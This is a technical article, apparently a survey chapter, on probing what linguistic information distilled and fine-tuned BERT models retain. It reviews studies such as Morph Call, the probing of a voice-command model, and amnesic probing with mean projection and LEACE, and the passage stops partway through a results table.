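The simplest way to match layers is by relative depth, so that layer 3 of a six-layer student corresponds to layer 6 of BERT-base. For TinyBERT, the experimenter can instead use the layer pairs from training. If these are evenly spaced, the four student layers learn from teacher layers 3, 6, 9 and 12. Both methods assume that a probe can decode a given property at the same relative depth in the student and the teacher, which may be wrong. Even among pre-trained models with the same number of layers, Fayyaz and colleagues found that XLNet accumulates linguistic knowledge in earlier layers than BERT, while ELECTRA holds it mainly in the final layers.

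It is safer to plot the score at every layer of both models and compare the whole curves first, then the best layers. Choosing the best layers on development data is especially important here because the teacher has 13 candidate layers and a six-layer student has seven, so the teacher would otherwise be more likely to get a high best score by chance.

Unequal vector sizes are a separate problem. A linear probe for 45 tags has 34,560 weights on the teacher, BERT-base, but only 14,040 on the student, the four-layer TinyBERT, so the teacher's probe has more capacity to memorise words. The experimenter can probe the teacher's full vectors and then the same vectors reduced to 312 numbers, for instance by principal component analysis, which keeps the directions with the most variation. If the teacher's score falls to the student's level, the smaller size alone could explain the student's loss.

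Reducing a student's width can hurt performance more than reducing its depth. In *What is Lost in Knowledge Distillation?*, Mohanty, Roosta and Passban (2023) distilled RoBERTa into students of several shapes. On CoLA, the teacher scored 0.62, a student with half the layers scored 0.60, one with half-size vectors scored 0.53, and one with both reductions scored 0.47. They used task scores rather than probes, so these figures don't show which linguistic information the narrower students lacked.

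To determine what distillation contributed, the experimenter needs more than a comparison with the teacher and should run the same probe on a model with the student's architecture, trained on the same text without a teacher. The untrained encoder should also have the student's architecture. Each model needs its own word-embedding baseline, except in conditional probing, where the models being compared should share one fixed set of word vectors.

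Jiao and colleagues' results show why it matters to compare a distilled model with one of the same size trained without a teacher. The four-layer TinyBERT scored 44.1 on CoLA, below its teacher's 52.8 but well above the 19.5 of an ordinary BERT of its size. Part of TinyBERT's lead over the ordinary BERT may come from its second training stage, which adds up to 20 altered copies of each training example.

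Ideally, the experimenter would also repeat the distillation with several random seeds. This takes a lot of compute, since training DistilBERT once took about 90 hours on eight GPUs. Experimenters who download the one published DistilBERT can't tell how much its probe scores were affected by chance in that training run.

### The Morph Call experiments

There is very little direct probing evidence on distilled BERT models. The results below come mainly from a 2021 paper on multilingual models and a 2020 master's dissertation. Neither study trained the student's architecture without a teacher, and neither used structural probes or measured description length.

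The paper is by Mikhailov, Serikov and Artemova (2021), in *Morph Call*. They built 46 probing tasks in English, French, German and Russian from Universal Dependencies treebanks. The tasks concern grammatical number, case, person and gender, and fall into four groups:

| Group | What the probe has to do |
|---|---|
| Features | tell whether a word has a property at all, such as number |
| Masked words | do the same when a mask symbol has replaced the word |
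| Values | name the value, such as singular or plural |
| Perturbations | detect an altered sentence, such as "It make a huge difference" |

Mikhailov and colleagues tested multilingual BERT, its six-layer distilled version, XLM-R (a multilingual model based on RoBERTa) and MiniLM. They describe MiniLM as a student of multilingual BERT, but Wang and colleagues say they distilled the multilingual MiniLM from XLM-R, so XLM-R is the right teacher to compare it with. The probes were logistic regressions, and the scores below are AUCs averaged over all layers, where 0.5 is chance level.

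Distilled BERT matched its teacher on 12 of the 13 feature tasks and scored 0.01 lower on the other. This is weak evidence that distillation preserved anything, because the tasks were too easy. A probe on weighted counts of short letter sequences, without any language model, scored within 0.05 of multilingual BERT on all 13 and matched or beat it on four.

The scores for number and gender levelled off at layers 5 to 8 of the 12-layer models and at layer 3 of distilled BERT, a similar relative depth. Mikhailov and colleagues conclude that the students mimic their teachers' behaviour across layers. Inherited weights could explain this for distilled BERT, since its third layer was initialised from a middle layer of the teacher.

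The masked-word tasks are more informative because the probe has to rely on context. The table shows the scores before and after the models were fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging.

| Masked-word task | Multilingual BERT | Distilled BERT | XLM-R | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English number | 0.68 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.64 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.59 → 0.61 |
| French gender | 0.66 → 0.69 | 0.72 → 0.67 | 0.69 → 0.62 | 0.68 → 0.60 |
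| French number | 0.71 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.63 | 0.73 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.65 |
| Russian case | 0.74 → 0.67 | 0.67 → 0.67 | 0.78 → 0.70 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Russian gender | 0.67 → 0.50 | 0.68 → 0.67 | 0.73 → 0.68 | 0.67 → 0.62 |
| Russian number | 0.71 → 0.50 | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.75 → 0.63 | 0.63 → 0.60 |
| Russian person | 0.59 → 0.53 | 0.62 → 0.52 | 0.69 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.52 |

Before fine-tuning, distilled BERT scored close to its teacher on most of these tasks and higher on three. MiniLM did worst on most of them and trailed XLM-R by up to 0.18. The training losses may explain the difference. DistilBERT learns to predict masked words, both from the text and from its teacher's probabilities. MiniLM copies only attention, so no part of its loss directly trains the vector at a masked position to represent the missing word. MiniLM's vectors are also half the size of XLM-R's, which Mikhailov and colleagues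 did not control for.

Fine-tuning lowered most of the masked-word scores. On Russian gender and number, multilingual BERT fell to chance level, while distilled BERT fell by only 0.01. XLM-R's scores fell by 0.12 to 0.14 on three of the seven tasks, which doesn't support Mikhailov and colleagues' description of it as less affected than the other models. On the feature tasks, fine-tuning left the scores unchanged or raised them slightly in nearly every case.

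In the perturbation tasks, all four models detected missing articles and other common words with scores of at least 0.94, but the letter-sequence counts did equally well. The tasks with a wrongly inflected word were harder, and the counts scored close to chance on many of them. Distilled BERT scored below multilingual BERT on all ten inflection tasks in German, French and Russian, by about 0.06 on average, and MiniLM scored below XLM-R on all ten, by about 0.07. Mikhailov and colleagues say that the models perform on a par in most perturbation tasks, but the consistency of these small gaps suggests that agreement between words is less accessible in the distilled models. The English tasks add little evidence, as one of them had only 60 test sentences.

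After fine-tuning, all four models became worse at detecting French verbs with the wrong number, but at different layers. Distilled BERT became worse only at layer 5, and MiniLM at every layer from 5 to 12.

Mikhailov and colleagues also trained linear probes on all layers at once and ranked the neurons by their weights. To detect errors in the case of a Russian subject, the probes relied mostly on layers 6 to 11 in multilingual BERT and 3 to 5 in distilled BERT, which are again at a similar relative depth. For errors in the gender of a Russian verb, the top neurons were spread across all layers of both models. The probes needed more neurons for case and person than for number and gender. For German case, the probe on distilled BERT used about 1,000 neurons, more than a fifth of the 4,608 in the model's six layers.

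Fine-tuning changed these counts in some languages. In French, both students needed fewer neurons for number and gender afterwards, while multilingual BERT and its student needed more for person. In German, the counts didn't change. A smaller count doesn't mean that a model has lost information, because the same information may be concentrated in fewer neurons.

### Knowledge that comes from the embeddings

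*Teacher-student knowledge distillation from BERT*, a dissertation by Sučík (2020), probed both fine-tuned and distilled models. Sučík fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA, SST-2 and a task of recognising what chatbot users want. He distilled each fine-tuned model into a small BERT and a small LSTM (a recurrent network), then probed all the models for ten sentence-level properties.

The students generally scored lower than their teachers on the probes, especially for properties that require understanding the whole sentence, such as whether two of its clauses have been swapped. This gap didn't always appear in their task scores. On SST-2, the LSTM reached 91.2% accuracy against the teacher's 91.5%, with about 140 times fewer parameters. The fine-tuned SST-2 teacher had already lost much of the linguistic information in its last layers, so part of the loss happened before distillation.

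In the small BERTs, probes for verb tense and for the number of the subject and object often did well only in the bottom layers. Sučík suspected that this information came from the word embeddings, which he had copied from other trained models. To test this, he trained new students for CoLA and SST-2 from entirely random weights. Probes of these students scored worse on the three properties and no longer did well in the bottom layers. So the original students had not learned all of this information from their teachers' predictions.

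A simple rule also did fairly well on the same properties. It labels the subject plural if any word in the sentence ends in "s", and the verb past tense if any word ends in "d". High probe scores for these properties are therefore weak evidence that a student model encodes sentence structure.

### Distilling syntax into a student

Other researchers have distilled models from teachers chosen for their ability to model syntax, and evaluated the students through their behaviour and task scores. In *Scalable Syntax-Aware Language Models Using Knowledge Distillation* (2019), Kuncoro and colleagues trained an LSTM student with a teacher that builds a parse tree as it generates a sentence. Distillation made the student better at giving grammatical sentences a higher probability than similar ungrammatical ones. In *Syntactic Structure Distillation Pretraining for Bidirectional Encoders* (2020), they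 used the same kind of teacher while pre-training BERT. This reduced errors on tasks such as parsing by 2% to 21%, but results on GLUE were mixed.

In *Mimic and Conquer*, Fei and colleagues (2020) distilled several tree-based models into one LSTM, which outperformed them on four tasks that depend on syntax. These experiments show that distillation can transfer grammatical knowledge to a student model, but not how much of BERT's own knowledge survives in DistilBERT, because DistilBERT's teacher has no explicit parse trees to pass on.

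### Similar scores from different computations

*Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton et al., 2021, cited in Haskins and Adams's *Distilled Circuits*, 2025) found that a student model large enough to copy its teacher can still struggle to match the teacher's output probabilities, because the training objective is hard to optimise. A low probe score on a student therefore doesn't show that a network of that size can't hold the information.

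Haskins and Adams compared how teachers and students compute their answers. Their main task was to continue a series of numbers scattered through a text, such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". They disabled one component at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct number over the previous one fell. These are their results for matched components of BERT and DistilBERT:

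| Component | Change in BERT | Change in DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head that detects numbers | −6.6% | −100% |
| Attention head that passes them to the final token | −10.8% | −44.3% |
| A feed-forward block in the middle layers | −84.4% | −100% |
| The feed-forward block in the last layer | −76.7% | −5.0% |

DistilBERT mostly depended more on individual components than BERT did. Disabling a single component lowered performance by an average of 6.3% in BERT and 16.9% in DistilBERT. Some of this difference is expected because DistilBERT has half as many components. The exception was the last layer, where BERT relied on its block far more than DistilBERT did, even though the two models' activations there were very similar (cosine similarity of 0.93).

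The percentages for the BERT pair need caution because neither model was good at the task. On a larger sample, DistilBERT slightly preferred the wrong number on average, so there was little performance to lose. The evidence from GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT2 is stronger because both could do the task. Disabling the number-detecting head reduced the preference for the correct number by 33% in GPT-2 and 88% in DistilGPT2. Linear probes, however, showed no loss in the student. They could identify every number in the series perfectly from layer 6 of GPT-2 and layer 4 of DistilGPT2 onwards.

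In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues more broadly against judging students by a single score. Distillation trains the student to match its teacher on selected signals, such as output probabilities on the training text, and may leave other abilities unconstrained. Wang collects published examples of students that kept their main score but lost robustness, well-calibrated confidence or accuracy on particular groups, and proposes that researchers state which abilities matter for the intended use and what the student lost.

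The same problem can arise when the scores come from probes. In the Morph Call results, probes of MiniLM and XLM-R both score 0.99 at detecting whether a Russian word has grammatical person. When a mask replaces the word, the score falls to 0.69 for XLM-R and 0.51 for MiniLM, barely better than guessing.

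## A worked case: one fine-tuned and distilled model for voice commands

Engineers who build a voice assistant may fine-tune BERT on their commands and then distil the result into a much smaller model. In *Can We Use Probing to Better Understand Fine-tuning and Knowledge Distillation*, Hościłowicz, Sowański and colleagues (2023), from Samsung's research institute in Poland and Warsaw University of Technology, probed such a model at both stages. Their production work led them to ask whether fine-tuning destroys BERT's general knowledge of language, how much fine-tuning data is best, and how much linguistic information a distilled model contains. They concluded that probing in its current form is poorly suited to such questions.

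### The commands, the models and the probes

For each command, the model must identify the intent (the action the user wants) and the slots (the action's parameters). In "play Radiohead on Spotify", the intent is to play music, and the slots are "Radiohead" and "Spotify". BERT gets two task heads, one that predicts the intent and one that labels each token to find the slots. A command counts as correct only if the model gets the intent and all the slots right.

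The data consists of 5,200 sentences, with 51 intents and 29 slots, from five of the 20 domains in a synthetic corpus that Sowański and Janicki introduced in *Leyzer* (2020). According to Sowański's doctoral thesis (2023), people wrote grammars that generate patterns such as "play SONG by ARTIST", and a program filled in the names. Hościłowicz and colleagues used 80% of the sentences for training and 10% for testing. They also wrote 164 harder test sentences, with names and grammatical constructions that don't occur in the training data.

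They call the task head the primary decoder because it is trained together with the encoder, and they call a probe a secondary decoder. Training leads the encoder to arrange information so that the primary decoder can use it, but the training loss has no term for how easily a secondary decoder can extract information.

Hościłowicz and colleagues used structural probes, edge probes for part of speech, and conditional versions of both, all on the encoder's last layer only. They ran these on the commands, with parse trees from the Stanford parser, and on 16,621 sentences of general text with hand-annotated trees. The general text came from the Universal Dependencies collection. They do not say which of its treebanks they used, but it is almost certainly the English Web Treebank, which Universal Dependencies lists as having 16,622 sentences.

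### Scores during fine-tuning

The table gives task accuracy and UUAS at different points in fine-tuning. UUAS is the share of true parse-tree links that a structural probe recovers. In the first row, BERT is frozen and training updates only the task heads.

| Passes over the data | UUAS, commands | UUAS, general text | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT frozen | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
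| 5 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 60 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.97 |

Fine-tuning on the commands lowered the probe's score on them by 32 points, twice as much as on general text. Hościłowicz and colleagues had expected the score on the commands to improve.

The fine-tuned model's final 0.50 on general text is probably about eight points above the baseline of linking each word to the next. The reported figure for that baseline is 0.49, but it seems to come from Hewitt and Manning, who measured 48.9% on the Penn Treebank. The general text here uses the Universal Dependencies format instead. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) reports a baseline of only 41.5% on English trees in that format.

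The result looks worse against a different baseline. Chi and colleagues gave multilingual BERT random weights above its trained embeddings, and it scored 57.4%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different models and layers. But a network with random weights has learned no grammar beyond what its embeddings contain, so if fine-tuned BERT scores lower, the probe may be having trouble recovering even the words and their positions from the last layer.

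The scores fell at different times on the two kinds of text. On general text, ten of the 16 points lost were gone after five passes, when task accuracy was only 0.45. On the commands, most of the drop came after the tenth pass, and UUAS was still changing after accuracy had settled at 0.97. A hundred passes is a lot of fine-tuning, since Devlin and colleagues used three. With 4,160 training sentences, it comes to 416,000 examples, more than one pass over MNLI. Stopping after 30 passes would not have lowered accuracy and would have kept five points of UUAS on the commands, although one run isn't enough to establish that this would happen again.

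When Hościłowicz and colleagues increased the amount of fine-tuning data, accuracy again rose and the probing scores fell. They don't report holding the number of training steps constant, so the models given more data probably also trained for longer. The experiment therefore can't show which dataset size is best for preserving linguistic information.

### Three versions of the intent head

They also compared three inputs to the intent head: the CLS vector, the average of BERT's output vectors, and their sum. The three models were almost equally accurate, but UUAS ranged from about 0.45 to 0.70, and part-of-speech F1 from about 65% to 85%.

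The intent head's input determines which of the last layer's output vectors the intent loss acts on directly. This is only the CLS vector in the CLS version, but all of them with the average or the sum. For a command of *n* tokens, the sum is *n* times the average, so with the same head weights, a change in one token's vector affects the intent scores *n* times as much. The slot head uses every token's vector in all three versions.

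This is the study's best evidence that a probe's score depends on more than the task. All three models learned the same task from the same sentences to about the same accuracy, so the task can't explain the 25-point range in their scores. Hościłowicz and colleagues suggest that the head affects how the encoder structures its linguistic information. The head could also affect how much of that information the encoder loses, and the scores can't be used to distinguish these effects. Part of the range may be due to chance, because they report no repeated runs and the CLS version's UUAS fell by eight points between passes 60 and 100.

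### The student and the undistilled model

The student has two layers with two attention heads and starts from random weights. Its teacher is the fine-tuned BERT with the CLS version of the intent head. For both intents and slots, the student's loss is the cross-entropy with the correct labels plus the cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities. Hościłowicz and colleagues also trained the same small model without a teacher, a comparison that many distillation studies leave out.

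| Model | Accuracy, test set | Accuracy, harder sentences | Conditional UUAS | Conditional part-of-speech F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen BERT | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Student | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Undistilled small model | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The conditional scores, measured on the commands, show how much syntactic information the last layer adds to that in the model's own embedding layer. On the usual interpretation, it adds almost none in any of the last three models. Yet fine-tuned BERT handles twice as many of the harder sentences as the student.

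The conditional scores could not fall far. Even frozen BERT gained only 0.05 and 0.07 on the commands, compared with 0.15 and 0.11 on general text, because the embeddings already supply most of what the probe needs. As a rough estimate from the published figures, the embedding layer alone scores at least 0.77 on the commands. A probe given both the embeddings and the last layer should score at least the 0.82 that frozen BERT's last layer gives alone, and subtracting the gain of 0.05 leaves 0.77. The embedding layer includes position vectors, and in sentences built from patterns, the words and their positions may determine most of the tree.

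This also means the drop in the last layer may be less serious than it looks. If fine-tuning left the embeddings largely unchanged, a probe given both the embeddings and the last layer would fall only from about 0.82 to 0.79. The embedding layer would then still supply most of the information behind the 32 points that the last layer lost. The conditional scores can't confirm this because each model has its own baseline, which for the two small models is an embedding layer trained only on the commands.

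The harder sentences don't show that distillation helped. The student's 0.27 and the undistilled model's 0.23 differ by about seven sentences out of 164. If the two results are treated as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.27 × 0.73/164 + 0.23 × 0.77/164) ≈ 0.048

The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.05 to +0.13, so it includes zero. A paired test would be better because both models were tested on the same sentences. It uses only the sentences that exactly one model got right. The distilled model got seven more sentences right, and the exact version of this test finds that difference significant at the 5% level only if the undistilled model alone got at most one sentence right. Hościłowicz and colleagues don't report how many sentences each model alone got right.

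The student's lead on the ordinary test set, 0.94 against 0.90, is about 21 of 520 sentences, or 2.4 standard errors. This is better evidence of a benefit, though the scores may come from a single training run of each model. Fine-tuned BERT leads the student on the harder sentences by more than five standard errors, so the choice of sentences is very unlikely to explain the gap.

But BERT's lead may have little to do with grammar. Pre-training gave BERT useful vectors for many names that never appear in the commands. The small models had no pre-training, so a word piece missing from their 4,160 training sentences keeps an essentially random vector. A probe for parse trees or parts of speech wouldn't necessarily detect this difference.

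The distillation was also unusual because the best student came from a temperature of 0.01, which multiplies every gap between the teacher's logits by 100. If the top two logits differ by 0.1, the top label gets more than 99.99% of the probability. *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026) explains that distillation normally relies on the teacher's probabilities being more informative than plain labels. At 0.01, almost all of that extra information disappears, and the student learns only the teacher's first choice, which on the training data is presumably almost always the correct label. The experiment is therefore a weak test of whether distillation can pass on linguistic information. Hościłowicz and colleagues report that other temperatures and teachers didn't significantly change the student's probing results, but those results may have been too close to zero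 to show a difference.

### How far the conclusion holds

Hościłowicz and colleagues conclude that a low probing score can mean either that the information is absent or that it is hard to decode. They warn that catastrophic forgetting might be much smaller than probing results indicate, or might not occur at all. They think probing will have little use for models like theirs until researchers can measure decodability or design probes that don't depend on it. As an alternative, they suggest testing only whether a type of information is present, not how much.

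They are right that their scores can't distinguish the two explanations, though much of the uncertainty comes from how they designed the experiments. They probed only the last layer, but parse trees are easiest to recover from the middle layers. Chi and colleagues reached 80.1% on English with layer 7 or 8 of multilingual BERT, while frozen BERT's last layer scored 0.66 here. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, which tested newer models, all 13 probes scored best in the middle of the network and declined near the output. We therefore can't tell from the 16-point drop on general text whether parse trees can still be recovered from the middle layers.

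The results on the commands have further problems. A parser can make the same mistake in every sentence built from a pattern, such as taking "google" for a noun in "google QUERY", and a probe can learn such repeated mistakes especially easily. When the data is split by sentence, the same patterns also appear in both the training and test sets. Four patterns account for 83% of the Leyzer commands for adding a calendar event, according to Sowański's figures, so a probe could score well by memorising their trees.

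The commands also lack a chain baseline, which links each word to the next and can score well on short commands. In "play Radiohead on Spotify", the true links are play-Radiohead, play-Spotify and on-Spotify, and a chain gets two of these three right, or 67%. If the chain did nearly as well on the whole test set, it would score above the fine-tuned model's 0.50.

Finally, Hościłowicz and colleagues did not measure codelength. They write that they "have not yet found any works about information decodability", but Voita and Titov had published description-length probing almost three years earlier, in March 2020. Hewitt and colleagues also discuss it in their paper on conditional probing, the method Hościłowicz and colleagues used, and point out that the two methods can be combined. The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that UUAS, F1 and conditional scores from the last layer can't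 distinguish lost information from information that is hard to decode.

### A repeat of the study

Repeating the experiment requires commands with reliable syntax trees. *Building Annotated Parallel Corpora Using the ATIS Dataset* (Cesur, Kuzgun and colleagues, 2024) provides hand-annotated trees for 5,432 spoken questions about flights. The annotators agreed on 91% of the links in English, so even a perfect probe might not score much higher than that. ATIS is also a standard dataset for intents and slots, so the same sentences can be used for both fine-tuning and probing.

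Universal Dependencies' *UD English Atis* has 4,224 training sentences. Half could be used for fine-tuning and half for training the probes, so that no probe trains on sentences used to fine-tune the encoder. The questions contain only 932 different word forms, which will make the word-embedding baseline strong. The repeat should therefore also use the English Web Treebank, where the encoder's layers have more room to improve on that baseline.

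These are the models to compare, with five random seeds for each one that involves training or random weights:

| Model | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Original BERT | starting point |
| BERT fine-tuned with each of the three intent heads | separates the effect of the head from chance |
| BERT fine-tuned on dependency parsing | checks that the probes can detect a gain |
| BERT with random weights above its trained embeddings | shows what mixing words achieves without learning |
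| Two-layer student distilled at temperatures of 0.01 and 2 | tests whether the teacher's full probabilities help |
| Two-layer model without a teacher | baseline for distillation |
| Both kinds of small model, starting from BERT's word embeddings | separates knowledge of words from the effect of distillation |

The parsing model should show a clear gain. In *75 Languages, 1 Model* (2019), fine-tuning multilingual BERT on the English Web Treebank raised its UUAS on that treebank from 65.48 to 79.67. If there is no such rise in the repeat, its probes may also be missing losses.

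The experimenter should save each fine-tuned model after 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 passes through the training data, because a single final checkpoint could reflect both early changes and the much slower deterioration of hidden states that Luo and colleagues found. They also found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, makes this deterioration happen earlier, so every run should use the same weight decay setting.

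Structural probes should run on every layer and on a learned mix of all the layers, with the chain baseline recalculated for each corpus. *Derivational Probing* (2025) used such mixes and found no decline in BERT's UUAS towards the last layer. A drop in the last layer but not in the mix would mean that other layers still supply the information.

A bilinear probe gives a codelength directly because it assigns a probability to each word's possible heads, whereas a structural probe produces only distances. In an 11-word sentence, each word can depend on any of the other ten or be the root, so the uniform code takes log₂ 11 = 3.46 bits per word. For part of speech and dependency labels, the experimenter can follow *Subspace Chronicles* (2023), which measured codelengths for both in 2,610 probing runs on nine tasks. The experimenter should also compute a conditional version of every codelength,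 with the original BERT's word-piece vectors as the shared baseline.

Half of the ATIS training set has about 24,000 words, so the uniform code for their heads takes about 83 kilobits. The last layer might then give results like these invented ones:

| Model | Loss after training on all the probe data, bits per word | Codelength, kilobits |
|---|---|---|
| Original BERT | 0.5 | 20 |
| Fine-tuned model A | 0.5 | 32 |
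| Fine-tuned model B | 1.8 | 50 |

Model A's probe ends up as good as the original's but accumulates 12 more kilobits of codelength while learning, so the information is still there but harder to decode. Model B's probe has a much higher final loss. If a larger probe and more data don't close that gap, it is a serious possibility that the information was erased. Comparing final loss and codelength can also explain the differences between intent heads. If the heads only rearrange information, a larger probe should reach about the same final loss on all three models, even if the codelengths differ.

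The harder test set should also be larger. An 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 0.27 and 0.23 requires about 1,800 sentences if the two results are treated as independent, though a paired test could need far fewer. The set should include both new names in familiar patterns and familiar names in new constructions. If BERT's lead over the student appears mainly with the new names, it probably comes from knowledge of words, and a syntactic probe is the wrong tool for explaining it.

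The fine-tuned models alone produce 975 sets of hidden states for each corpus, from three intent heads, five seeds, five checkpoints and 13 layers. Using all five checkpoints for one head and only the final checkpoint for the other two reduces this to 455.

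## Testing whether the model uses what the probe finds

A probe that recovers verb tense from a fine-tuned BERT shows that the hidden states encode tense, but not that the task head's predictions depend on it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) separated encoding from use by training models on a task in which tense could not help.

One experiment used older sentence encoders built on GloVe vectors, not BERT. They were trained on MNLI, where a model judges whether one sentence implies another, using only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it couldn't help a model choose between labels. For comparison, the same models were also trained on equally many pairs of mixed tense. Probes then tested whether each version's representations distinguished past from present tense, a task where guessing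 scores 50%.

| Sentence encoder | Probe accuracy, mixed tenses | Probe accuracy, past tense only |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of word vectors | 82.4 | 82.2 |
| Recurrent network, average of states | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Recurrent network, maximum of states | 81.1 | 81.0 |
| Recurrent network, last state | 80.4 | 78.4 |

The probes recovered tense almost equally well whether or not it could help with the training task. Their training and test sentences had different verbs, so memorising verbs can't explain this. Most of the information came from the GloVe vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues trained the averaging network on all of MNLI, the probe scored 82.5% with pre-trained word vectors and 61.4% with randomly initialised ones.

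BERT's pre-training gives it far more linguistic information than GloVe vectors contain. A high probe score after fine-tuning may therefore reflect information left over from pre-training, even if the new task doesn't require it.

### Amnesic probing

A more direct test is to delete the property from the hidden states and see whether the model gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base and its original task of predicting words:

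1. Train a linear probe for the property on the last layer's hidden states.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what remains and remove its directions too. Repeat until a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered hidden states to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure its accuracy.

To remove a direction *w* from a hidden state *h*, the experimenter subtracts the part of *h* that lies along *w*:

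h′ = h − (w·h / w·w) w

If h = (3, 1) and w = (1, 1), then w·h = 4 and w·w = 2, so h′ = (3, 1) − 2(1, 1) = (1, −1). A probe with weights *w* now gives every altered vector a score of zero. Other directions may still predict the property, so the method repeats the removal. Each round removes up to one direction per label, so 18 rounds with 41 dependency labels remove up to 738 directions.

Almost any change to the hidden states could damage word prediction, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions as a control. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

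| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction, random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
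| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A linear probe found phrase boundaries with about 84% accuracy, but removing this information did not hurt word prediction. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use it in earlier layers. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation (0.085) with how much removing a property hurt word prediction, though six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

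In this test, BERT could see the words it had to predict. When a mask hid each word instead, accuracy started at 57.0%. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered it to 33.3%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6%. Accuracy fell most on function words. It dropped from 82% to 17% on determiners such as "the" and from 78% to 4% on conjunctions, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In one sentence, BERT's prediction changed from "and" to "rotate".

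The masked test with dependency labels is uninformative because accuracy was 4.67% both after removing the property and after removing random directions. Elazar and colleagues removed 820 directions from vectors with only 768 dimensions, so the random control should have erased the vectors completely.

### False alarms from probe-based removal

A probe may use features that are only correlated with the property, in which case removing what the probe finds also deletes those features. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that this can happen even when the property has its own feature that perfectly separates its labels.

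One of their test cases is MNLI, where contradictory sentence pairs often contain negation words such as "never". Suppose the hidden state has one feature for contradiction and one for negation, and the task classifier uses only the sign of the first. Four kinds of sentence pair are equally common:

| Sentence pair | Hidden state | After one round of removal |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction, with "never" | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
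| Contradiction, without "never" | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |
| No contradiction, with "never" | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| No contradiction, without "never" | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |

The proof concerns probes that maximise the margin, which is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point. A probe for negation that uses only the second feature has a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally puts all four points about 1.41 from the boundary, so training selects it. One round of removing its direction, (1, 1), makes the first and last rows identical, so the task classifier has to guess on half the sentence pairs, although it never used negation. The round also removes negation only partly, because the second number in the other two rows still shows whether the pair contains "never".

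Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments with RoBERTa. They trained classifiers on data in which the concept never varied, so the classifiers had no reason to use it and removing it should have made no difference. On MNLI, repeatedly removing negation reduced accuracy to chance at every correlation they tried between negation and contradiction, except zero. Amnesic probing would therefore have wrongly indicated that the classifiers used negation.

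Removing random directions doesn't guard against this error, because random directions seldom coincide with a task feature. Elazar and colleagues used a more helpful control, in which they gave the word-prediction layer the correct label for each word after removal and retrained it. With the 12 part-of-speech tags, accuracy recovered to 97.3%, so the missing tags could account for the loss. With dependency labels, it reached only 73.8%, which suggests that removal had also deleted other information. Even a full recovery needs careful interpretation, because retraining with the labels raised accuracy by three to four points when nothing had been removed.

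### Removing fewer directions

Mean projection calculates the average hidden state for each label and removes the directions in which the averages differ, so it doesn't require training a series of probes. In the example, the average is (0, 2) for pairs with "never" and (0, −2) for pairs without it. Mean projection therefore removes only the negation feature, and the contradiction classifier still works.

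Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved that making the averages equal is exactly what linear removal requires. For convex losses such as cross-entropy, a linear probe's loss can't be lower than it would be if every hidden state equalled the average for its label. If those averages are all the same, the probe can do no better than ignore its input. Their method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal with the smallest possible average squared change to the hidden states:

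r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average of all hidden states. *W* rescales them so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that vary with the label, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling.

Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the BERT experiment with all three methods. The table shows word-prediction accuracy with the words visible, which was 94.12% before any removal. Each "random" column shows the accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

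| Property removed | Repeated probes | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 8.74 | 4.67 | 79.49 | 93.98 | 86.82 | 93.71 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.60 | 4.86 | 65.39 | 93.85 | 70.96 | 94.01 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 72.95 | 90.21 | 86.87 | 94.05 | 90.18 | 93.95 |

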